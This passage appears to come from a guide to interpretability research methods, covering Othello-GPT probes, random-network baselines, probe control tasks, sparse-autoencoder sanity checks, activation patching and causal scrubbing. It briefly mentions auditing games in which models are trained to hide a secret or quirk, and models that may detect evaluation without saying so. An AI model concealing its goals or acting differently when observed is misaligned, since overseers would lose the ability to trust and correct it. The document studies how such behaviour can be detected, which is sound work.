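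Nanda trained linear probes on odd and even moves separately, and they were almost perfect. He then reversed the activation's coordinate along the "mine or theirs" direction, and the network began predicting moves that were legal on the altered board. He called this intervention the weakest part of the investigation. He had only a handful of cases, he had to adjust the strength of the edit, and one edit worked better a layer earlier than the rest. He acknowledged in the post that making such choices after seeing the results contaminates a test.

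The hypothesis also had something like an informal preregistration. Nanda had heard that Chris Olah and Martin Wattenberg, one of Li's co-authors, had independently discussed the question. Olah predicted that the probe was computing on top of a linear representation, while Wattenberg thought the representation was truly nonlinear. A prediction that could have failed deserves more weight than an explanation invented after the result.

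Wattenberg then joined the follow-up. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, tested the probes on 1,000 held-out games:

| Probe | Labels | Best accuracy at any layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

Andrew Lee, who ran all the experiments in this paper, replaced the case studies with the 1,000-case test that Li and colleagues had designed. Adding one vector at each layer to flip a disc left 0.10 errors on average, about as good as the original method's 0.12, compared with 2.72 with no intervention. The edit also worked for removing a disc, which Li and colleagues had not tried. It worked only when applied at enough layers, so the result was slightly less clean than the first weekend's edits had suggested.

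The formal study also found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. The account didn't predict this, because a network that uses the board to choose moves should compute the board first. Editing the network's internal representation of the board still changed its late-game predictions, so Nanda and colleagues suggested that several circuits work in parallel. They presented the paper in December 2023 at BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models.

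Later research has mostly supported the linear account and added detail. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that linear probes succeed even on a single-layer Othello-GPT. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) raised objections to the earlier methods, trained seven families of language model on the game, and used a different approach that still found support for an internal board. In *MetaOthello* (2026), linear probes also worked, though less well, on networks trained on several variants of the game at once. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) measured how much of the board can be predicted without working out which discs get turned over. Its linear probe reached 99% accuracy with the relative labels and closed 92% of the gap between that simpler prediction and a perfect score. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear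 Directions* (2026) points out that separate probes for each square ignore structure the squares share, so the linear account may itself be incomplete.

Nanda corrected only part of what Li and colleagues had concluded. They were right that the network represents the board and uses that representation, and a linear probe still can't distinguish black from white. Their mistake was to assume that the network stores colour. More data or stricter statistics on the same labels would only have made them surer that linear probes fail. They needed another hypothesis, and Nanda found it by exploring the network's neurons. The original paper also helped him a lot. Li had released the model, data and code, the true state of every square was known, and a systematic test was ready to reuse. One success under these conditions isn't enough to show whether working quickly is good policy for the field.

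### Signs of exploration presented as confirmation

Readers seldom see the order in which researchers did things, but papers often contain clues. One is a specific choice with no reason given, such as results from layer 17 alone or an edit of strength 8. Readers can check whether the paper reports results for other layers and strengths, and whether it says when the researchers made the choice. It is also a bad sign if the researchers tested the hypothesis on the same prompts that suggested it.

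Another clue is a standard of success that is first stated alongside the result. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) shows how to avoid this by labelling each analysis as preregistered, exploratory, a pilot, or done afterwards under a rule written before the researchers saw the result. In one preregistered test, accuracy rose by 6.4 points, which many researchers would call an improvement. The threshold had been set at 8.25 points, so the paper reported the result as unclear.

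Readers should also be suspicious when a paper reports only successful predictions. The predictions may have been written after the results, or the tests may have been impossible to fail, as with McCann's trivial passes. People who make risky predictions get some of them wrong, and *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) lists every preregistered prediction that failed. Readers should check which experiment was preregistered, too, because the headline finding may come from a different one.

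Exploratory work can show several of these signs and still be right. Nanda's Othello post had hand-adjusted edits and no systematic test, but Nanda said at the start that the core results took about 20 hours and that some of the finer details were probably wrong.

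## Comparing a finding with random networks and simpler methods

Li and colleagues also tested their probes on an untrained copy of Othello-GPT, and the linear probes did almost as well there as on the trained network. The copy served as a null model, which is a system known to lack the claimed mechanism. If the same analysis seems to find the mechanism in the null model too, the original result is weak evidence for it.

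### Choosing a null model

A good null model keeps everything about the original model except the property the claim is about, so the right choice depends on the claim. Some of the options below randomise the embeddings (the lists of numbers that initially represent each token), while others keep the trained embeddings.

| Comparison | What stays the same | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights throughout | The architecture and the inputs | Does the result depend on training at all? |
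| Random layers on trained embeddings | The architecture, inputs and embeddings | Do the layers add anything to what the embeddings already contain? |
| Shuffled or random labels | The network and its activations | Could the probe have learned any set of labels this well? |
| Random directions | The network and the number of directions | Is this direction special, or would another do? |
| Random circuits of equal size | The network and the number of components | Do these components matter more than others? |
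| Partly trained checkpoints | The architecture and the earlier part of training | When in training did the result appear? |

A finding often needs more than one comparison. A probe that does better on a trained network than on a random one may be picking up information that was already in the trained embeddings, and only a comparison with a network that has trained embeddings and random layers would show this. A random network also doesn't help test a claim about one particular direction, since any direction in the trained network might have a similar effect.

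### Saliency maps and control tasks

An early example is *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), which starts from a very simple model, $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. Gradients measure how sensitive the output is to each input, so a gradient-based explanation of this model is just the pair $(w_1, w_2)$, and changing the weights has to change the explanation. The researchers checked whether this also held for image classifiers by comparing saliency maps before and after randomising all the weights, then one layer after another, then single layers on their own. They also compared maps from a normal network with maps from one trained on shuffled labels. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, lists guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM among the methods whose maps did not depend on the weights or the training data.

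*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) challenged the verdict on guided backpropagation, finding that the outcome depends on the images. The paper tested the method on constructed images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed this test because it highlighted the relevant object for the trained network and gave a visibly different map for a random network. A method can therefore fail a comparison because of the test data, so researchers who drop it after one failure may be dropping something useful.

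The usual comparison for probes comes from *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019). They studied ELMo, a language model from 2018, and tested whether a probe's high accuracy at reading parts of speech reflected what ELMo had encoded or what the probe itself had learned. Their control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so "cat" might always count as a preposition. Linguistic knowledge doesn't help with this task, so the probe has to memorise each word's tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

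A linear probe reached 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. The larger probe is slightly more accurate on the real task, but it can learn meaningless labels almost as well as grammar. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units raised the selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by 0.1 points. Dropout, a common remedy that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, didn't reliably help.

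Measuring selectivity can also change conclusions about the network. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggested that probes can identify the word itself more easily from the first layer, which helps them memorise.

That explanation points to a weakness in the method. If a network represents word identity clearly, the control task becomes easier and selectivity falls, even if the probe is sound. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) encountered this problem. Its probe, which uses a prompt to extract the property from the language model, scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. It was the worst probe in the study by selectivity, but the best in the comparison with random models. The researchers attributed the conflict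 to the assumption that a representation can't help with the control task if the labels are random.

More recent work designs controls to test for the specific shortcut that researchers suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising the position. One control gives all activations at a position the same random label, which shows how well a probe can do from position alone. The other shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, to test whether the probe can tell successes from failures within a position. The researchers scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than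 a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). All 50 probes at the layers they focused on beat the shuffled version, by an average of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

### A dead salmon and a random BERT

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis of the time found places in the fish's brain that significantly predicted the emotional situations, because it tested a great many places without correcting for the number of tests.

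*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise on BERT, a language model from 2018, with all its weights randomised. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and looked for correlations between its activations and whether a sentence was positive. Several correlations were nominally significant, and a simple probe also predicted sentiment better than chance. The researchers deliberately didn't correct for multiple tests, and they acknowledge that a standard correction would remove the correlations. They are more worried about results that are far better than chance but no better than those from a random network.

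Their remedy is a significance test against randomised networks. The researcher picks a score, such as probe accuracy, and measures it on the real network to get $T_{\text{obs}}$. Then the researcher randomises the network $B$ times, repeats the whole analysis each time, and counts how often a random network does at least as well:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

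With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is $1/21$, about 0.048, just under the conventional threshold of 0.05. The paper applies the test to three kinds of probe, using 100 random networks for each.

For sentiment, probes on every layer of the real BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on random networks at any layer. A random network still gives each word its own consistent set of numbers, so averaging over a sentence preserves a good deal of information about which words were in it, and a probe can learn that "terrible" usually means a bad review. A probe's accuracy on this task is therefore poor evidence of what BERT learned. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, and its lead over the random networks was larger in later layers.

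For parts of speech, only the middle layers do better than the random networks. The researchers warn that this doesn't mean the other layers lack the information. Much of it is already in the embeddings, and random layers preserve it, so the interesting quantity is how much the trained layers add.

In the third test, researchers re-examined the well-known claim that language models learn where places are in the world. They kept the trained embeddings of Pythia-160m and randomised the layers above them. The embeddings alone predicted about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude, and passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%. Trained layers did somewhat better than random ones, and the difference was clearly significant by the end of the network. The claim still holds, although much of the geographic information was already in the embeddings.

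These comparisons often take little compute because they don't require retraining the language model. Some null models, such as a random rotation of the activations at one layer, need at most one run of the network. The paper exempts exploratory work from these comparisons. It also rightly calls beating a random network "a low bar", since several incompatible explanations of a trained network could all do so.

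### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Researchers usually judge the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) by how well a language model can describe them. One model reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and writes a description. A model is then given passages with some tokens marked and uses the description to predict whether the feature responds to those tokens. Researchers have often treated high scores on this test as evidence that an SAE has found real features.

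Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several randomised versions of them. They drew most of the random weights to match the mean and variance of the trained ones, because the size of the weights affects how activations grow from layer to layer. They also used the models' initial weights from before training. As a control, they ran the trained network on random numbers drawn afresh for every token, so that a repeated word had a different input each time.

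In the largest model, the scores for trained and randomised networks overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. The randomised networks were also closer to the trained network than to the control in how well the SAEs reconstructed their activations. Random networks from the start of training resembled the trained network less than those with matched weights did, so a researcher who used only networks from the start of training would have seen a somewhat larger difference.

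Heap and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Most words and topics turn up rarely, and a random network may preserve this pattern, which SAEs are designed to detect. Or a random network may make its activations sparser than its inputs. Small simulations supported both ideas, but the paper doesn't establish which matters more in real transformers.

The trained networks did differ from the random ones in a way the scores didn't reflect. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens each feature responded to. In random networks, features at every layer tended to respond to only one or a few tokens. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract things. A feature that responds to a single word is easy to describe, so it can get an excellent score even if it reveals nothing about what the network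 learned.

Other researchers have found clearer differences between trained and random networks. Bricken and colleagues found in 2023 that automated scores clearly separated trained one-layer transformers from random ones. Random networks also scored relatively low in Heap and colleagues' smallest models, but the difference narrowed as the models grew. In 2024 Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that board games are unlike language, because a useful concept in chess, such as a knight fork, need not be rare. The results suggest that the scores fail for larger language models, which are the ones people most want to understand.

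An earlier version of the paper was titled "Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers". The new title is about the metrics, which fits the evidence better. Heap and colleagues say they do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones.

### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Randomising the network tests whether an SAE's scores depend on the network's training. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, instead kept the trained network and randomised parts of the SAE. An SAE has an encoder, which sets how strongly each feature is active, and a decoder, which holds the dictionary of directions. The researchers trained three restricted versions. In the frozen decoder version, the directions stay at their random starting values. In the frozen encoder version, the patterns that activate each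 feature stay random, and the encoder learns only a threshold. In the soft-frozen decoder version, each direction can move, but its cosine similarity to its random starting point (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) must stay at or above 0.8.

They trained these on two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one layer of Llama-3-8B, using 500 million tokens of text, and compared them with ordinary SAEs on four kinds of score:

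- Explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that the SAE reproduces.
- Interpretability is how accurately a language model, given a description of a feature, predicts which passages activate it.
- Probing picks the single feature that best predicts a concept, such as the language of a text, and measures how accurately it does so.
- Causal editing swaps feature values between, say, "Paris" and "Tokyo", then checks whether the model moves Paris to Japan while still holding that people there speak French.

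According to the abstract, the baselines "match" trained SAEs, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. The full results for one popular design, BatchTopK, on layer 12 of Gemma are less tidy:

| Score | Fully trained | Frozen decoder | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
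| Probing, one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The headline figure for probing comes from the frozen decoder, and the figure for editing comes from the soft-frozen decoder. No single baseline matches the trained SAE on every measure. Korznikov and colleagues also ran significance tests over all three layers, with three training runs of each SAE. The trained SAEs were significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. It is therefore too strong to say that the baselines "match" trained SAEs. With only three runs, a non-significant difference isn't good evidence that two methods perform equally well.

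The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have the form

$$d = 0.8\,d_{\text{random}} + 0.6\,u$$

where training is free to choose $u$, provided it is at right angles to $d_{\text{random}}$. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activations typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so 0.6 leaves plenty of room for learning. The fully frozen decoder has no such room, and its editing score is only 0.55. When Korznikov and colleagues tightened the limit to 0.95, the editing score fell to 0.68, but even that limit allows a learned part of about 0.31.

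An edit that does nothing can get an editing score of about 0.5, because the score averages how well the edit changes the intended fact and how well it leaves others alone. On Llama, one frozen decoder scored 0.485, even though its explained variance was zero and its probing accuracy was 0.50, which is chance level. The trained SAE scored 0.527. Close results near 0.5, which include all those on Llama and on Gemma's other layer, are therefore weak evidence of whether random SAEs are as good as trained ones. They suggest that the editing score is a poor measure in those cases.

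The probing result is the most damaging. A dictionary of untrained directions scored 0.69, compared with 0.50 for guessing and 0.72 for a trained SAE. It therefore achieved nearly nine-tenths of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the dictionary's size. Among 73,728 features, some will line up with a concept such as sentiment by chance, and the test picks the best one. A paper that reports 0.72 without this comparison misleads readers about how much its SAE has learned.

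None of these scores can show whether an SAE found the features the network uses, because nobody knows what those are. Korznikov and colleagues therefore also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, packed into 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They trained four SAE designs on these activations and counted a feature as recovered if the SAE had a direction whose similarity to it was above 0.8.

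When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, all four designs reached an explained variance of 0.71. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them common ones, while TopK recovered 43%. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200, yet its explained variance was still about 0.67. This is good evidence that an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well using the wrong features. TopK's result also shows that the features could be recovered from the equal-frequency data, so the data don't explain why the other designs failed in that case.

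The implications for SAEs trained on language models are less clear. The artificial features were independent of each other and pointed in random directions, and real features probably have neither property. TopK's advantage also didn't carry over to Gemma, where its frozen versions stayed competitive. Korznikov and colleagues call their findings a critique of evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". An SAE may have learned real features that these scores don't reflect, but that claim needs other evidence.

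They recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE train all three baselines on the same data, use several runs where feasible, and report the difference on each score separately. Each of their SAEs took about 12 hours to train on one A100, a chip commonly used for AI, so three runs each of a new design and its three baselines would take about 144 hours. The extra time would matter little to a large laboratory but a lot to a student with access to only one chip.

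### Comparing with a cheaper method

A method can beat every random baseline and still be a waste of effort if something simpler works just as well. For tools that read activations, the obvious simpler method is reading the model's output. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison using CHIVE, an automated system that looks for odd behaviour in a language model and tests explanations by editing the prompt.

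In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a short program and gave the range of `randomNum(10, 2)` as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. This error appeared in 26 of 30 responses when the function's inputs were named "max" and "min". After CHIVE renamed the inputs "a" and "b", it appeared in 1 of 30, so the original names evidently caused the error.

Karvonen and colleagues turned such experiments into 1,294 claims that a particular edit would change a particular behaviour. An edit counted as changing a behaviour if the behaviour's frequency moved by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if it moved by at most 15. AI agents then estimated how likely each claim was to be true. Some agents saw only the transcript, while others could also use one of three tools on Gemma's activations: a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about activations) or a natural-language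 autoencoder (a model trained to describe activations in words). The table gives the AUROC for each setup.

| Agent | Transcript only | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped, and two of them made Gemini considerably worse. The result was the same on a second model, Qwen3-8B, and with different limits on how much the agents could use the tools. Karvonen and colleagues also had Claude Fable 5 try overnight to improve the prompts and settings, without success. The group includes people who had helped develop the activation oracle and the natural-language autoencoder, so they had good reason to hope for a better result.

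The agents did take the tools into account. With the natural-language autoencoder, Claude's accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on edits that had no effect, but fell from 73% to 63% on edits that changed the behaviour. The tool's descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, which the agent could already see in the transcript. They almost never connected the two, and stated the cause outright for only three of the 479 edits that changed the behaviour.

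The same kinds of tool had done well in earlier "auditing games", in which researchers train a model to hide a secret or a quirk and others try to find it. Karvonen and colleagues think the planted behaviour makes these games easier. A hidden word stands out because it shows up in the activations but nowhere in the conversation. With natural behaviour, the cause is usually somewhere in the prompt, and it is hard to work out which part matters.

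The comparison didn't test activation patching, because the agents could read activations but not change them. Changing them would have come close to running the experiment the agents were supposed to predict. Most of the behaviours were also fairly simple, and anyone with access to the model could have tested the edits directly. Interpretability tools are most valuable when no direct test exists, for example when a model may have detected that it is being evaluated but its output doesn't mention this.

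Those are also the cases in which nobody can check the tools. Anthropic often uses them in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge in a blog post about the study that most of these case studies lack a comparison with simply reading the transcript. Without one, readers can't tell how much the tool contributed. Karvonen and colleagues advise treating causal claims based on such tools as "suggestive evidence" for now.

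A common defence of the tools is that they are good for suggesting hypotheses, even if they can't confirm them. Karvonen and colleagues tested this with a simple comparison too. They took four published cases in which the natural-language autoencoder had suggested why a model behaved oddly, described only the behaviour to two older Claude models, and asked for five guesses at the cause. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. In one case, a model had answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data contained badly translated examples, and Claude Opus 4.1 guessed this cause first nine times out of ten.

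## Testing causes, and how causal tests mislead

Karvonen and colleagues' agents could only read activations. Tests that change activations usually provide the strongest evidence in an interpretability paper. The table lists five such tests, roughly from least to most demanding.

| Test | What the researcher does | What a positive result supports | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Removes a component's contribution | The output depends on the component, for these prompts and this replacement | One run per component, prompt and replacement |
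| Activation patching | Copies a component's whole activation from another prompt | The component carries information that differs between the two prompts | The same, plus carefully matched prompts |
| Subspace patching | Copies only the part of the activation that lies along one or a few directions | Changing these directions can control the behaviour | The same, plus finding the directions, often by training |
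| Causal scrubbing | Makes every replacement that the explanation says is harmless, all at once | The network does about as well using only the information the explanation names | A complete, formal hypothesis and special code |
| Interchange intervention | Swaps the activation said to hold a variable, then compares the output with an algorithm's prediction | The network behaves like the algorithm under these swaps | A fully specified algorithm, and usually a trained map from activations to variables |

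### Ablation and self-repair

Researchers who ablate a component have to choose what to put in its place. Zero is the simplest choice, but later layers may rely on the component's usual output, so performance may drop only because zero is an abnormal value. The average can be abnormal too. If a component outputs 1 on some prompts and −1 on others, its average is 0, a value it never produces. *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 post by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, recommends copying the component's activation from a random other prompt. This keeps the values normal but breaks their connection to the current prompt. It therefore tests whether the component carries information relevant to the task, which is usually what researchers want to know.

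A small drop after ablation is weak evidence that a component is unimportant, because other parts may take over, as the backup name movers did in GPT-2 small. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same kind of self-repair in a language model with 7 billion parameters. They used 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they measured how much it directly added to the logit of the predicted word, and how far that logit fell when they ablated the layer. For most layers and prompts, the fall was smaller than the direct contribution. Without self-repair, one would expect it to be at least as large, because ablation can also disrupt later layers.

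Suppose an attention layer adds 10 to the correct word's logit and a later MLP subtracts 4, leaving 6. If a researcher ablates the attention layer, a later attention layer now adds 4 and the MLP subtracts only 1, leaving 3. Ablation therefore lowers the logit by only 3, even though the ablated layer had contributed 10. The later layers have made up for 70% of the loss, which is about what McGrath and colleagues found in the middle of their model.

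Wang and colleagues guessed that GPT-2's backup heads came from dropout, which trains a network to cope with missing parts. McGrath and colleagues found backup behaviour in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation. They conjecture that training itself may occasionally break components, which would reward backups.

Because of self-repair, ranking components by ablation can place important ones too low. Researchers can check for self-repair by measuring how later layers change after an ablation, or by ablating likely backups together. This takes a lot of computing. McGrath and colleagues found that replacing a layer's activations with those from a single other prompt gave noisy results, so they used 15 other prompts. Ablating all 64 attention and MLP layers this way on every prompt would take about 1.2 million runs.

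### What a patch compares

Activation patching can only detect information that differs between the two prompts. If the corrupted prompt swaps Mary and John, a component that detects sentences about giving will have nearly the same activation in both runs. Patching it will barely change the output, even if the output depends on that component.

Some researchers corrupt the prompt by adding random noise to its internal representation instead of changing its words. Redwood Research objects that noise produces activations the network doesn't normally have, and that it may do nothing if the activations are much larger than the noise. Zhang and Nanda found in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* that both the type of corruption and the metric can change which components seem important. A result that holds under several reasonable choices deserves more confidence than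 one reported for a single choice.

A full search takes a lot of compute here too. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so testing each at 15 token positions takes 2,160 patched runs for one pair of prompts. Gradient-based approximations need much less compute, but they have to be checked because they can be as unreliable as the one McCann abandoned.

### The subspace-patching illusion

Patching a whole component changes everything stored there, not only the feature of interest. Subspace patching changes only the part of the activation along a chosen direction. Let $v$ be a direction of length 1, and let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be how far the activations on prompts A and B extend along it. Patching from A into B gives

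$$a_B' = a_B + (p_A - p_B)\,v$$

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, by Makelov and colleagues, shows how this can go wrong, using a tiny network that takes a number $x$ and returns it. The network has three neurons, with activations $h_1 = x$, $h_2 = 0$ and $h_3 = x$. In one version, its output is

$$y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3$$

Normally, only the third neuron affects the output. The first is causally disconnected, meaning its activation never affects the output. The second is dormant. It is always zero, but setting it to another value would change the output.

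Now treat the first two neurons as one component with a two-dimensional activation. With $x = 1$ the activation is (1, 0), and with $x = 5$ it is (5, 0). Patch from the second run into the first along the diagonal $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The activations extend $1/\sqrt{2}$ and $5/\sqrt{2}$ along this direction, so the patch adds

$$\frac{4}{\sqrt{2}} \cdot \frac{(1, 1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (2, 2)$$

The patched activation is (3, 2). The third neuron is still 1, so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the network had received 5 as input.

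| What the researcher patches | First two neurons afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0) | 1 |
| The first neuron | (5, 0) | 1 |
| The second neuron | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Both neurons | (5, 0) | 1 |
| The diagonal direction | (3, 2) | 5 |

The difference between the inputs comes from the disconnected neuron, and the patch moves half of that difference into the dormant neuron, which can affect the output. A researcher who saw only the last row might conclude that the network stores $x$ along the diagonal and uses it. Copying the entire component has no effect, as the fourth row shows, and this is a warning against that conclusion.

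For a direction at angle $\alpha$ to the disconnected neuron, the amount that reaches the dormant neuron is proportional to $\cos\alpha\,\sin\alpha$, which is largest at 45 degrees. Training to find the direction with the biggest effect can therefore move towards an equal mixture of the two neurons.

Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in GPT-2 small while studying how the S-inhibition heads signal to the name movers whether to avoid the first or the second name. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it produces the desired output. They ran DAS on the residual stream after layer 8, which has to carry this signal, and on the MLP in layer 8, which seems to play no part in the circuit. The MLP's internal activation has about four times as many dimensions as the stream it writes to, so many changes inside it never reach the rest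 of the network.

| What the researchers patched | Fall in logit difference | Predictions reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
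| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

A fall of more than 100% means that, on average, the model came to prefer the other name. Patching the direction in the residual stream shifts the model towards the other name with or without the direction's disconnected part, and patching the whole stream does too. In the MLP, most of the direction's effect depends on its disconnected part, and patching the whole MLP activation slightly strengthens the original answer.

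The researchers also trained a direction on an MLP with random weights and added the resulting change to the real MLP's output. This reduced the logit difference even more than the original direction had. The random MLP had learned nothing about names, so the patch's success is weak evidence about what the real MLP learned.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern when they switched 40 pairs of facts in the larger GPT-2 XL, a result that also matters for research on editing facts. They expect the illusion wherever an unused MLP lies between two components that communicate, but their argument for this is informal. They recommend patching at bottlenecks such as the residual stream and checking which components write to the direction and read from it.

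### The reply by the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed DAS, object to the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that a direction can have a disconnected part and still be the right one, because real activations can also vary in directions that don't affect the output.

They illustrate this with the same tiny network, treating all three neurons as one component. The direction (0, 0, 1) is clearly a sound explanation, because it picks out the neuron that determines the output. The test for an illusion removes the part of the direction that has no effect through the output weights (0, 2, 1), which leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1 gives an output of only 1.8 with this vector, compared with 5 for the original direction, so the test classifies the sound explanation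 as an illusion.

The result depends on the vector's length. Patching normally uses a vector of length 1, but this one is only about 0.45 long. Rescaled to length 1, it gives the full 5, so the sound direction passes. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the apparent illusion larger, but the direct calculation doesn't support this. However, the misleading diagonal also passes after rescaling. Without rescaling, the diagonal gives 2.6 and both directions fail. The test can't distinguish the two directions in this network in either case, which supports the reply's broader point.

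Wu and colleagues also dispute the evidence from GPT-2. The MLP direction reversed only 4.2% of predictions, which they count as a failure to find any relevant structure. They warn that the fall in logit difference can exaggerate an effect. If the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves but the answer stays the same. The warning is fair, but GPT-2's average logit difference on the task was about 3.3, or odds of roughly 27 to 1 in favour of the right name. A 46.7% fall in the logit difference reduces those odds to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues add that several heads carry the signal, so one component could hardly reverse many answers by itself.

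The criticism of the experiment on facts seems stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction trained this way may only produce one memorised answer, and Wu and colleagues would not accept it as an explanation.

The two groups mostly agree about the measurements. Wu and colleagues repeated the search in GPT-2 and found accuracies of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the 2024 conference version of the original paper, which says that subspace patching is not inherently unsuitable for interpretability.

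They still disagree about what to call a dormant pathway that a patch activates. Wu and colleagues consider it an interesting fact about the network's causal structure. That is reasonable if the question is what an intervention could make the network do, but the MLP direction gives the wrong answer about how the network normally tracks the names. It is also unclear how common such directions are in practice, and which test would reliably separate them from sound ones. Removing the disconnected part isn't enough, but the MLP result also failed two checks that don't depend on the disputed definition. It did not hold when the researchers patched the whole component, and a random MLP produced a similar effect.

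### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing tests a whole explanation at once, including its claims about what doesn't matter. Suppose a network receives three numbers and should answer "true" if the first or the second is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that part A checks the first number and part B checks the second. The first number is greater than 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so swapping A's activations between these inputs should not change the network's answers. Nothing should depend on the third number, so the researcher can replace it with one from any other input. Causal scrubbing works backwards from the output and makes random swaps of both kinds throughout the network. The researcher then measures how much of the network's performance remains.

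Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that judges whether brackets are balanced. It scored hypotheses on a scale where 100% is the network's normal performance and 0% is its performance when the labels are shuffled. A hypothesis about three attention heads scored 88% when it specified how two of them get their information, 84% when it specified this for the third, and 72% when it specified both. A more detailed hypothesis permits more swaps, so it has more chances to fail. A single run testing the most detailed version combined activations from up to 51 inputs.

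The second test concerned induction heads in a two-layer model. According to the simple account, such a head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever came next. This account preserved only 35% of performance on text where copying was likely to help, which is good evidence that it was incomplete. Redwood raised the score to 86% by letting the heads compare three tokens in a row and by adding other routes for information. That result is partly exploratory, because the researchers revised the hypothesis in response to its scores.

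A high causal scrubbing score doesn't prove an explanation right. If two features always occur together in the data, scrubbing can't show which of them the network uses. An explanation can also score too high if it leaves out heads that work against the right answer, such as the negative name movers, because the random swaps disrupt these heads and make the task easier.

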